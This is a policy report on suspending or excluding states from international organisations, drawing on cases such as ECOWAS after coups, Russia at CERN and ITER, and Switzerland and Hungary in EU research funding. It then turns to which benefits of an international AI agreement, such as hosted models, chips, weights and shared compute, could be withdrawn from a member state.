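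Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS but stayed in the African Union, which had also suspended them, though without closing borders or threatening to invade. This suggests that economic and military pressure drove them out of ECOWAS more than losing their say in its decisions did. Burkina Faso's exit weakens this inference, because ECOWAS had not closed borders with it. By then, however, it had a defence pact with the other two.

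Leaving also freed the three rulers from an organisation that could demand elections or take up human rights complaints through its court. In September 2025 they announced that they would also quit the International Criminal Court. Vabulas told Khan (2025), in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, that withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, which the court had not received by early December. She says that states that complete a withdrawal from the court are often trying to escape accountability. About 80 per cent of Africans in surveys want their countries to stay in such bodies, she adds, but citizens have little say in the matter when there are no elections.

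ECOWAS lost more than 70 million people and three of its founding members. Organisations generally survive departures, but a statistical study of 532 organisations found that losing founders can speed an organisation's end (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*). Losing an economically powerful member seems to help an organisation survive, often because it reforms or the member comes back. The Sahel states are founders without economic weight, so their departure is the less favourable kind for ECOWAS.

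An organisation may not protect itself by sparing a violator. Hellquist and Palestini recount that the Union of South American Nations kept mediating in Venezuela as Nicolás Maduro's government became authoritarian, and imposed no sanctions. In April 2018 six members, half the total, suspended their own participation in protest, and a year later the organisation had effectively collapsed. ECOWAS might have faced a similar revolt if it had not penalised the coup in Niger, since several of its presidents feared their own armies.

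### Back in, with the coup leader as president

Excluding Chad, soldiers took power ten times in eight African states between August 2020 and November 2025. The African Union suspended all eight. The ousted head of government returned only in Sudan, where the generals reinstated Prime Minister Abdalla Hamdok in November 2021 after mass protests and a freeze on foreign aid. He resigned six weeks later, and civil war began in 2023.

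Gabon and Guinea regained their membership rights by holding elections that their coup leaders won. Brice Oligui Nguema seized power in Gabon in August 2023 and won more than 90 per cent of the vote in April 2025. The AU lifted Gabon's suspension before the end of that month. Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, had promised not to run, but he did, and won an official 87 per cent in December 2025. The AU and ECOWAS both readmitted Guinea early in 2026. The AU's rules bar coup leaders from standing as candidates, but it readmitted both countries anyway. It had done the same in June 2014, when it readmitted Egypt days after Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the previous year's coup, became president.

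Readmission has some advantages. An elected government, even one elected unfairly, is a little more constrained than a junta, and permanent exclusion removes any reason to hold a vote. The AU also needs these governments for peacekeeping and mediation. But a plotter who studies these cases will see that he can keep both the presidency and the membership if he holds one or two elections under his own supervision and accepts exclusion from summits for some years (20 months in Gabon's case).

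In March 2009 Andry Rajoelina took power in Madagascar with the army's help, and the AU suspended the country for almost five years. Under pressure from the Southern African regional bloc, neither he nor the president he had ousted stood in the 2013 election, which led the AU to readmit Madagascar in January 2014. The rule against coup leaders standing for election can therefore be enforced when neighbours insist on it. Rajoelina won the presidency in 2018. On 14 October 2025, after weeks of youth protests, an army unit removed him, and the AU suspended Madagascar again the next day. The new ruler, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, spoke of elections within two years.

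In Guinea-Bissau, officers seized power on 26 November 2025, a day before the results of a presidential election were due. ECOWAS suspended the country on 27 November, and the AU did the same on 28 November. In December, ECOWAS rejected the junta's plan for a one-year transition and threatened sanctions on individuals. In January 2026, the junta set elections for 6 December, still about a year after the coup.

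### Do the clauses prevent coups?

A suspension clause could be worth having even if it never removed a junta, as long as it discouraged some officers from attempting a coup. The political scientist Jacob Wobig tested this in 2015 and found fewer coup attempts in democracies that belonged to organisations with democracy clauses. He reasoned that such a clause leads plotters, and the colleagues whose help they need, to expect that the new government will start out isolated.

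The finding is encouraging but open to an objection that Downs and colleagues raised about treaties in general. Governments with obedient armies may be more willing to sign democracy clauses, in which case the clauses would accompany stability without causing it. The wave of coups since 2020 took place under rules that had been in force for years. Those rules may still have prevented some attempts, which nobody can count, but the penalty clearly did not deter the officers in Bamako or Niamey.

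Hellquist and Palestini wrote in 2020 that regional sanctions had yet to be proven effective in promoting democratic rule, and the African coups of the next five years provided little evidence to the contrary. ECOWAS used soldiers when it did stop a coup, in Benin. On 7 December 2025, mutineers announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops fought back, Nigerian aircraft bombed the mutineers at Benin's request, and ECOWAS ordered its standby force to deploy. The attempt ended within the day, before a vote on suspension was needed.

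## What did exclusion from shared institutions and science do to Russia?

Russia was a harder target than the states that African organisations suspended for coups, because it has nuclear weapons, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and a large scientific establishment. After it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, governments in dozens of organisations had to decide whether to restrict its participation. None of the restrictions visibly changed how it fought the war. But the decisions differed enough to suggest what allows members to exclude a powerful state. The break in scientific cooperation is also the nearest precedent for shutting a country out of pooled compute.

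### Where Russia lost its place and where it kept it

The Council of Europe acted first, when 42 of its 47 members voted on 25 February to suspend Russia's right of representation, according to ESI's think-tank paper *Der Ausschluss Ozeaniens* (2022). In March it expelled Russia, ending a policy of "better include than exclude", under which it had hoped that membership would bring Russia closer to its standards. Brummer (2022), in *Der Europarat, Russland und das Scheitern der Einbindungspolitik*, considers that policy a definitive failure. Expelling Russia did not improve its conduct either, and ordinary Russians lost a remedy for human rights violations. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, with more than 17,000 complaints against it pending at the court in Strasbourg. A Russian law had already stopped the authorities from carrying out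 the court's newer judgments. In May, PISM, a Polish research institute, had warned in *Prospects for Russia's Exclusion from International Structures* (2022) that Russia might treat the loss of membership as release from some of its obligations.

The UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in April 2022, and Russia gave up its seat the same day. It ran for a seat again in October 2023 but lost with 83 votes. Bulgaria and Albania won the two available seats with 160 and 123 votes.

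Governments also used ordinary elections to remove Russia from governing councils. In October 2022 it lost its seat on the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, winning 80 of the 86 votes it needed, and it failed to regain the seat in 2025. In late 2023 it lost its places on the OPCW's Executive Council and on the council of the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping. Because no state has a right to be elected, governments needed neither a suspension clause nor a finding of violation. The ballots were secret, so a government could vote against Russia and stay on good terms with it. But a lost election comes with no conditions for return, so the losing state has no definite steps to take to regain its seat.

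Few organisations gave Russia material benefits worth withholding. The Council of the Baltic Sea States cut it off from a fund that co-finances regional projects, as reported in JURIST's *EU suspends Russia and Belarus from Council of the Baltic Sea States* (2022), and Russia left the council in May. The World Bank halted its programmes in Russia, but it had approved no new loans there since 2014.

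The table sets these cases beside bodies in which Russia kept its place.

| Body | What the rules allow | Result for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | Suspension and expulsion by two-thirds | Suspended, then expelled, March 2022 |
| UN Human Rights Council | Suspension by two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Assembly | Suspended, then resigned, April 2022 |
| Civil Aviation Organization council | Election by a majority | Lost its seat, October 2022 |
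| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | Consensus, or consensus without the accused state | Stayed; Belarus could have blocked a suspension |
| World Trade Organization | No clause for excluding a member that attacks another | Stayed; some members raised tariffs on its goods |
| G20 | No charter; members decide by consensus | Stayed |
| IAEA Board of Governors | The outgoing Board names the states most advanced in nuclear technology | Kept its seat |

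*Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations*, by Burmester and von Borzyskowski, is the fullest attempt to explain this variation. They compiled data on more than 90 organisations in which Russia was a member or observer between 2014 and 2025, and used a discrete-time event-history model to estimate how likely an organisation that has not yet acted is to act in the next period. They distinguish material measures from communicative ones, such as condemnation, and measures taken by the organisation from those that a group of members takes on its own. The tariffs on Russian goods are in the last category because the United States, the European Union and others imposed them without a World Trade Organization decision. Burmester and von Borzyskowski find that members' preferences and the organisation's authority jointly shape whether exclusion begins and which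 form it takes.

Neither factor is enough by itself. Most governments in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe would presumably have voted to suspend Russia, but Belarus could block the decision. The G20 has no charter that protects a member, but China and Indonesia, the host of the 2022 summit, would not agree to remove Russia. *The Limits of Expulsion* (2025) compares five institutions since Russia annexed Crimea and concludes that governments pursued expulsion only when the United States or its allies had a strong motive, the procedure was workable, and third parties supported it. It also finds that informal bodies are not necessarily more flexible. In 2014 the other members of the G8 could drop Russia because all seven agreed. The G20 was equally informal but included more governments friendly to Russia.

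Dependence on Russia matters mainly because it weakens other members' motive to exclude it. The United States did not try to remove Russia from the International Space Station, one of the five institutions, because replacing Russia's contributions would have been difficult and expensive. Russia also worked in two large international science projects and lost its place in only one, so comparing them allows a closer look at the role of dependence.

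### CERN lets an agreement run out

CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had cooperated formally with Soviet scientists since 1967. Russia was an observer and never a member, so it paid no share of the laboratory's general budget. Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked there, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow.

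On 8 March 2022 CERN's Council, made up of its member governments, suspended Russia's observer status. In June 2022 it declared that it intended to end cooperation, and in December 2023 it confirmed this. CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire (CERN, 2023). The Council gave notice, and the agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. By letting the agreement with Russia expire, CERN broke no promise and did not have to prove that Russia had violated anything. Russia's foreign ministry still called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

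CERN took nearly 33 months to go from suspending Russia's observer status to ending the agreement, and Russian scientists already there could keep working for most of that time. The delay weakened the pressure on Moscow, but CERN needed the time to find out who could take over the Russians' work.

Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that over 400 researchers were affected. About 90 found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay. The penalty was based on institute, not nationality, so a Russian physicist with a German employer kept full access. CERN gave priority to people essential to the accelerator or experiments, and to those in danger at home because they had signed statements against the war. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN data for a year to finish their theses.

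Russia's exclusion left CERN with a modest financial gap. Russia had paid 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards maintaining and operating the experiments, about 4.5 per cent of the cost according to The Moscow Times (2024). It had also promised upgrade equipment worth 50 million francs over several years, a total equal to roughly 4 per cent of what CERN spends in a single year. CERN and its partners will cover both. At ATLAS, one of the large detectors, teams moved Russian tasks and know-how to other institutes in the collaboration. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, told Physics Today that he thought this had succeeded in most cases, though science might suffer in some.

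CERN also kept everything Russia had already delivered. One detector contains brass from more than a million shell casings from an old Soviet naval stockpile, which arrived in 2002 and 2003. A state that gives hardware to a shared facility cannot easily take it back if the other members exclude that state. The same would be true of chips that a member installed in a shared computing centre in another country.

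In June 2024 the CERN Council voted on whether to end its agreement with Dubna too, but the proposal fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Swissinfo reports that only Hungary clearly opposed it, while many governments abstained. Because the agreements renew automatically, cooperation continued. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) required the support of two-thirds of all member states for the 2022 decision on Russia, and under a rule like that an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

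Opponents of this exception think it greatly weakens the exclusion. Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of the Dubna institute's budget and 93 per cent of its staff. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at ATLAS, pointed out that the institute works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under Western or Japanese sanctions for supplying the military. President Putin visited in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security. CERN replied that Dubna is an international body and that relations were by then largely symbolic. Existing work may continue, but no new joint projects can start and no new scientists can join. The arrangement seems to have settled, as the published record of the Council's June 2026 meeting, CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), lists no decision on Russia or Dubna.

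### Why ITER kept Russia

ITER is a project by the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 per cent, mostly by making parts for the machine. Russia's share includes one of the ring-shaped magnets that hold the fuel in place. The magnet, about nine metres across, left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, more than eight months after the invasion of Ukraine.

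When the EU banned financial support for Russian public bodies in April 2022, it exempted cooperation in space and under the ITER agreement, and Russia is still a member of ITER.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's status | Observer, with an agreement that came up for renewal every five years | Full member, under a treaty with an initial term of 35 years |
| Way to end it | Written notice | No clause for expelling a member |
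| What Russia provided | Scientists, running costs, some parts for upgrades | Custom-made parts of a single machine |
| Who could take over | Other institutes in the same experiments | Few manufacturers, after long delays |
| Other governments involved | Mostly European | Also China and India |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science* that countries are harder to exclude when they are harder to replace. Russia's long experience in space makes it difficult to exclude from the space station. In particle physics, they argue, its research base is less solid and depends on costly facilities abroad, so other countries can cut ties more easily. This probably undervalues Russian physicists, who had helped to design, build and run ATLAS. CERN could replace them because it still had the collider and dozens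 of other institutes had similar skills.

ITER's designers divided the work so that every member would gain industrial experience, which also made each member hard to remove. An AI agreement could have the same problem if one member made the memory chips for a shared computing centre and another ran its power supply. Members who only paid for identical machines would be far easier to suspend.

### What the research data show

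Russian science declined after 2022 on nearly every measure, but the effect of exclusion is hard to separate from the effects of Russia's war, its suppression of dissent and economic sanctions.

Zhang and colleagues used Web of Science, a database of scientific journals, with annual data from 2000 and monthly data from January 2022. Russia's output of articles fell sharply, but the proportion with a foreign co-author stayed fairly stable. They infer that foreign scientists were not refusing to work with Russian colleagues, and that the decline came mainly from causes inside Russia, such as political repression and emigration. They also found that the number of Russian articles in 30 Russian journals fell by 25 per cent between 2022 and 2023, which a foreign boycott could hardly explain.

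The stable share of joint articles is weaker evidence than it seems that much of the decline in Russian publishing had domestic causes. When the total shrinks, a stable share still means fewer joint articles. Shortages of imported equipment or trouble paying publication fees would also reduce joint and other articles together, leaving the share unchanged. In March 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirement that researchers publish in internationally indexed journals. This supports the domestic explanation, though the suspension was itself partly a reaction to isolation.

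In soil science, astronomy and pure mathematics, Russia's cooperation with the foreign institutes Zhang and colleagues examined mostly followed its earlier trend, but in particle physics it did not. Russia had ranked between fifth and seventh among countries publishing with CERN, then dropped to eighth in 2022 and sixteenth in 2023. Some of the fall occurred because the CERN experiments stopped naming Russian institutes in their author lists in spring 2023, so an article could contain a Russian physicist's work without counting as Russian. This would also explain why Russia's joint papers with China and India fell in this field, although neither country had imposed sanctions.

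*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) avoids the labelling problem by excluding articles with more than 100 authors from its collaboration figures. It uses data from the open index OpenAlex on about 1.5 million Russian publications from 2000 to 2023. Among researchers who stayed in Russia, partners in western and northern Europe accounted for 40.7 per cent of collaborations in 2013, 35.0 per cent in 2021 and 30.0 per cent in 2023. The decline sped up from about 0.7 percentage points a year before 2021 to about 2.5 afterwards. The share of partners in eastern and south-eastern Asia, chiefly China, rose from 5.5 to 12.6 per cent between 2013 and 2023. In 2023 China overtook both Germany and the United States as Russia's main research partner, according to *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* (Science|Business). Chinese partners could not replace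 access to CERN, however, because China had no comparable collider.

Estimates of how many researchers left depend on the method.

- Ding counts researchers whose published affiliation moved abroad for good, and finds more than 5,500 departures from Russia in 2023.
- Lovakov (2025), in *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers*, subtracts arrivals from departures in the Scopus database. Russia lost about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024, with physics, computer science and mathematics among the worst affected.
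- Chemistry World's *Estimates suggest at least 2500 scientists have left Russia* reports a newspaper's count from an online register of researchers, which covers only those who keep an entry there.

Ding also used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend in departures forward and measures how much later figures differ from it. Departures jumped by about 3,300 in 2022, and their yearly growth increased by about 2,900. But Ding's data cover only two years after the invasion, too few to establish a new trend, and departures had already been rising since about 2020. Ding does not claim to have proved a cause.

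Emigration accounts for only part of the loss. The number of researchers publishing from inside Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023, many times the number who left. Most of these researchers presumably stayed but stopped publishing, at least in places the index covers. Delays in indexing may also explain some of the drop. Among those who stayed, research in nuclear physics, plasma physics and some materials science shrank, while research on food security and economic development grew. Ding attributes the decline to sanctions that cut off equipment, supplies and contacts. That is plausible for experimental physics, but Ding did not test it separately.

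The best-designed study covers economics, a field that needs no laboratory. *The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025) compared articles by authors based in Russia with others in the same issue of the same journal, using 18,119 articles published before 2022. After the invasion, the Russian articles received about 6 per cent fewer citations than the others. Most of the missing citations would have come from Russia itself, which suggested that Russian economists were publishing less. A second comparison, with foreign economists of similar career age and record, confirmed this. The Russians published 9.4 per cent fewer journal articles, but their total output, including unpublished papers, did not fall.

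Russian economists were thus writing as much as before but having more trouble publishing in journals, particularly English-language ones. Rejection by editors, payment problems and a preference for domestic journals could all have contributed. Economists lost no shared facility, so exclusion may have a larger effect on fields that depend on one, though no study here isolates that effect.

The losses to partners are also poorly measured. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the German laboratory DESY, argues in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) that European scientists lose the chance to work on Russian projects such as NICA, a new collider at Dubna. He sees little benefit in return, because most Russian and Belarusian scientists oppose the war. He also fears that young physicists who can't work at CERN will use their skills for the Russian military. Hryn'ova's argument about sanctioned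 institutes raises the opposite concern, that cooperation may already have been helping military research. Neither gives figures, so it is unclear whether ending cooperation denied anything to Russia's weapons programmes.

### Did Moscow change course?

None of these studies links exclusion from an organisation or laboratory to a change in Russian state policy. The Russia analysis website Riddle accepts that exclusion can have real effects on technology, science and the economy, but judges that it rarely decides a state's foreign policy. The enforcement theory would predict this, because Russia's leaders had already accepted enormous military and economic losses to pursue the war. Losing a council seat or access to a collider could add very little to those losses.

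Russia did adapt its science policy. Its university programme, Priority 2030, emphasises technological independence, and Ding describes new incentives to work with countries such as China and India. But the government launched Priority 2030 in 2021, before Russia lost any of these ties, so exclusion at most reinforced an existing move towards self-reliance.

Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist, wants to keep CERN's link with Dubna as a channel for later cooperation. Gerson Sher, who ran American scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and Russia for decades, told Physics Today that cooperation will resume when the war ends. CERN did not set terms for resuming cooperation, whereas the OPCW set terms for restoring Syria's rights. The CERN Council would need to approve any new agreement, and its members have not announced what Russia would have to do first.

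### Switzerland loses access to European research money

Russia could treat losing access to foreign science as a minor loss. Switzerland and Hungary relied much more on the European Union's research fund, which excluded them, than Russia did on foreign science. The fund, now called Horizon Europe, is worth about €95 billion over seven years. A country outside the EU can become an associate, paying into the fund so that its researchers can compete for grants on the same terms as everyone else.

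In February 2014 Swiss voters approved quotas on immigration. Their government declined to sign a protocol that extended free movement of workers to Croatia, a new EU member. The EU broke off talks on association, and Swiss researchers temporarily lost access to the EU's most prestigious grants. In September the EU offered partial association until the end of 2016, with full association to follow only if Switzerland accepted the protocol. The Swiss parliament approved the protocol in June 2016. In December it passed an immigration law without quotas, and the government then ratified the protocol. Full association began two weeks later.

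The research programme gave the Swiss government a deadline, but it was only one reason to give way. Quotas would also have breached the free-movement agreement, and if that agreement had ended, so would a set of others that give Swiss firms access to European markets.

Switzerland's second exclusion lasted longer. In May 2021 the Swiss government abandoned seven years of negotiations on a general treaty with the EU, which then refused to let it join Horizon Europe. Switzerland spent more than a billion francs of its own to replace the grants, but it could not replace the competition with researchers from the rest of Europe or the right to lead joint projects. Universities complained that talented people were going elsewhere. In September 2021 parliament released a payment of 1.3 billion francs to poorer EU states that it had been holding back, but the EU did not readmit Switzerland.

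New negotiations began in March 2024 and ended that December. The Swiss government agreed to keep its rules in line with EU law in the parts of the single market it joins, to accept arbitration in which the EU's court interprets that law, and to make regular payments to poorer EU members. In return, the EU opened most research competitions to Swiss applicants from January 2025, and the two sides signed the association agreement in November 2025. The EU restored this access before Switzerland had ratified the rest of the package, which was unlikely to go to a popular vote before 2027. The Swiss concessions also bought better access to markets and electricity trading, so it is impossible to tell what research access alone was worth, though it was clearly one of the things the Swiss government most wanted back.

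### Hungary replaces the grants and keeps the trusts

In 2021 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, transferred most of the country's public universities to trusts. Ministers and other allies of his party sat on many of the boards, and trustees generally served without a fixed term. In December 2022 the other EU governments concluded that this arrangement created conflicts of interest in spending EU money. Under a 2020 regulation that protects the EU budget, they barred new EU grants to the trusts and the institutions they run, including 21 universities. Existing grants continued. The decision needed only a qualified majority, so Hungary could not veto it.

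Hungary made partial concessions. Ministers resigned from the trusts' boards in early 2023, and parliament adopted new conflict-of-interest rules in late 2024. In December 2024, the European Commission decided that the rules did not go far enough. The government meanwhile set up its own student exchange scheme and a fund for international research. The trusts remained in place, and the ban was still in force at the start of 2026.

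Hungary's case differs from Switzerland's partly in who bore the loss. Swiss universities could press their government to settle, and the government risked little politically by helping them. In Hungary, students and researchers lost the grants, and the government could have recovered the money only by giving up control over the universities.

Hungary did make a larger concession when more money was at stake. In 2023 it strengthened the independence of its courts, and in December the Commission released about €10.2 billion in other EU funds. The release came a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine, and many members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of buying his cooperation. Hungary had kept its vote while its funds were frozen, which gave Orbán something to bargain with.

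## Which AI benefits can be taken back?

When EU governments barred Hungary's university trusts from new research grants, existing grants continued, and the universities kept whatever earlier ones had paid for. An AI treaty body would often be similarly unable to take back benefits that members had already received. A revocable service is a benefit that the provider delivers continuously and can stop, such as access to a hosted model. An irrevocable transfer is a benefit that nobody can recover, such as knowledge or downloaded model weights. Many of the benefits members might share fall between these two categories.

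### From hosted models to trained people

The table starts with the benefits that are easiest to take back. The times are rough estimates because they depend on the terms of supply and on how fast AI advances.

| Benefit | Time needed to stop it | What the state keeps | How fast that loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Minutes | Saved answers, and software built around the model | Months |
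| Hours on a shared cluster | Minutes to days | Results and models it has already copied out | Months to a few years |
| Chips that need licence renewal | Until the current licence runs out | Idle machines, and whatever they have already computed | At once, if the lock holds |
| Chips owned outright | Nobody can stop them remotely | Working machines | Several years |
| Model weights | Never | A complete working copy | Months compared with newer models, but its abilities do not fade |
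| Training methods | Never | The knowledge | One or more years, until better methods replace them |
| Trained people | Never | Their skills, unless they emigrate | Many years |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey that rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, reports that cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely. But a state could keep part of a model's ability even after losing hosted access to it. If the state had collected enough of the model's answers, it could train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation.

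The operator of a shared cluster can also control what users copy off it. If the rules kept partly trained models on the cluster until the treaty body had approved them, a suspended state would lose its unfinished work as well as its future computing time. Without such a rule, the state could copy out a nearly complete model the day before the suspension vote.

A supplier can refuse spare parts and software updates for chips that a state owns, though the chips keep running. They fall behind newer ones, but Ansari cites research showing that developers need less computation each year to train a model of a given ability. A five-year-old chip may therefore help train a more capable model than it could have when it was new.

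Weights are worse for the treaty body, because a state that holds them can also change the model. Ansari reports that adapting a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. A state that had lost all other benefits could go on adapting its copy for years. The copy would fall behind the best models, which matters if the aim is to put pressure on the government, but much less if the fear is that the model can help plan a cyberattack.

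A treaty body can still withhold the next delivery of anything in the last four rows, such as newer chips, the next version of the model, or another training course. That penalty does little harm at first and more as the state's existing stock ages. Cutting off a hosted model, by contrast, does the most harm on the first day and less as the state finds a replacement.

### What nuclear aid left behind

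The Soviet Union helped China build a nuclear industry in the 1950s and promised it a sample atomic bomb. In June 1959 it refused to deliver the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its experts. China kept the unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and the engineers who had worked beside the Soviet specialists. Those engineers finished the plant, and China used its uranium in the first bomb it exploded, in October 1964. The cut-off probably delayed China's bomb but came too late to prevent it.

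A country can keep using published designs after its membership benefits are suspended. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, the source of its plutonium, resembles a British type from the 1950s whose details were public.

Several researchers have tested whether such cases are typical. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) used data on the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972 to test whether countries that received aid were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They found that this was true of aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the making and reprocessing of reactor fuel, and they describe the effect as both substantial and statistically significant. They argue that some aid makes a weapons programme cheaper, so more governments start one.

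It is also possible that governments ask for fuel-cycle projects because they are already interested in a bomb. The typical project cost only about $70,000 a year, so this seems more likely than that the aid created their interest. Even inexpensive training may matter, though. Either way, a treaty body has reason to treat requests for fuel-cycle projects differently from requests for cancer equipment.

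In 2009, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann made the broader claim that even routine civil nuclear cooperation raises the risk of proliferation. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) quotes his conclusion that "Atoms for peace become atoms for war." Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries with more agreements were more likely to seek and to acquire nuclear weapons, particularly when they faced a military threat.

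Hymans argues that a recipient does not necessarily gain everything the other side provides. Recipients often fail to absorb the practical know-how that makes equipment useful. The recipient's government also needs scientists who will spend years on a secret project, and foreign cooperation gives those scientists other choices. They can emigrate, or they can stay and argue with their government because they have other career options.

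Hymans tests this on Yugoslavia, which received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states when controls were minimal. If aid reliably produced weapons capacity, it should have done so there. Instead, the scientists' foreign ties made them harder to control, and the programme collapsed. One country cannot show how often this happens, and China is an obvious counterexample. But Hymans also cites statistical work by Philipp Bleek that did not support Fuhrmann's claim. In some of Bleek's models, states that received civil aid were less likely to acquire weapons, though Bleek distrusted this result and attributed it to some factor he had left out.

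In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) finds that countries that built or ran power reactors were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek nuclear weapons. Among countries that had a weapons programme, those with reactors were not significantly more likely to complete it. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract the attention of foreign intelligence services and inspectors, and that a country with an energy programme has more to lose from sanctions. He describes the evidence for these two mechanisms as preliminary.

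Miller's result is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's, because a power station and a fuel-cycle project are different kinds of help. Together, the studies suggest that the danger depends on what a state receives. In AI, the closest match to fuel-cycle aid would be training methods and the weights of advanced models, while a hosted medical model is more like a power station whose fuel comes from abroad. AI also has the brain drain that Hymans describes. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. This emigration is a serious loss for a lagging state that wants its own industry, but it also means that teaching people may leave less expertise in the country than the table implies.

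### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to make chips revocable by building a lock into them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that checks how the chip is used. Ansari describes another design in detail.

1. The chip holds an allowance that falls with each calculation.
2. To renew it, the chip generates a random number and requests a licence for that number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence.
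3. The licensing authority signs the request with a secret key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key fixed in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up again.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the lock disables essential circuits and the chip stops working properly.

Thousands of copies of this lock would be spread across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat them separately. Each copy needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari thinks this estimate leaves little margin, because the locks would also need protection against attackers who measure their power use or disturb their voltage.

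Several governments could share control of the licences. If five hold keys, the number of approvals needed for renewal determines who can cut a state off.

| Approvals needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any keyholder can cut off a state that has kept the rules |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | A majority decides |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | A single ally can keep a violator's chips running |

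With this kind of lock, a keyholder that does not respond has the same effect as one that refuses. A cyberattack or a change of government in one country could therefore shut down hospital computers in another, unless the rules allowed for delays.

None of this technology is ready. Ansari classes off-switches in chips and remote disablement as needing research and development. He puts control by several parties, which he discusses as a way to approve large training runs, in his lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such locks, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, a project begun in 2026 would produce widespread locks between about 2031 and 2034.

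*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that adoption is a bigger obstacle to control through hardware than technical feasibility. Ansari's ratings make that hard to accept for licence locks, though he also considers remote disablement politically speculative because importing states would be giving foreigners power over their infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests subsidised trials in health systems, farming advice and schools, where the political difficulties are smallest, but a treaty body would be least willing to use the lock there.

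A state with physical possession of the chips can attack them. Ansari expects national laboratories to be able to break into individual chips, but not to do so economically on thousands. He is more worried that a state might corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. But a violator may not need to break into chips, because a government willing to break the rules openly could move its work to chips without locks, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. Many such chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide.

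Locks might be more useful for protecting model weights. The same hardware could encrypt weights so that only approved chips could read them, so a state could not use its copy elsewhere. That would move weights up the table from the irrevocable transfers to somewhere near licensed chips. It would depend on hardware that does not yet exist, and on nobody having copied the weights before they were encrypted.

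### Computers in a third country

An agreement could instead place the shared computers in a state that neither supplies the chips nor receives the benefit, and the recipient would use them over the internet. If the recipient broke the rules, the host would close its accounts or, in an extreme case, switch off the machines reserved for it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power to a whole facility as the reliable last resort, since an operator can do it from a single point.

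Most of the technology for this already exists, because the arrangement is ordinary cloud computing in an unusual location. Ansari rates account suspension and physical inspection as deployable now. Software could also check that the chips are still in the host country by timing their replies to known servers, since no signal travels faster than light. He rates this check as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

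Getting rival states to trust a shared data centre is the harder part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a centre, perhaps newly built in a neutral country, that would check members' claims about their AI work by rerunning parts of it. Any firm in the supply chain might have hidden a weakness in the chips, and building hardware that all sides trusted could take years of joint work. A centre that only provided computing time could use less trusted hardware, but members would hesitate to put military or health data on it.

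Access can also still be cut off under this arrangement, though by different parties. The host could seize the machines or give in to pressure from a neighbour. The chip supplier could refuse replacements, and the supplier's government could restrict who uses the chips abroad. Ansari notes that proposed American rules have sought to limit cloud services that would give barred customers equivalent computing power.

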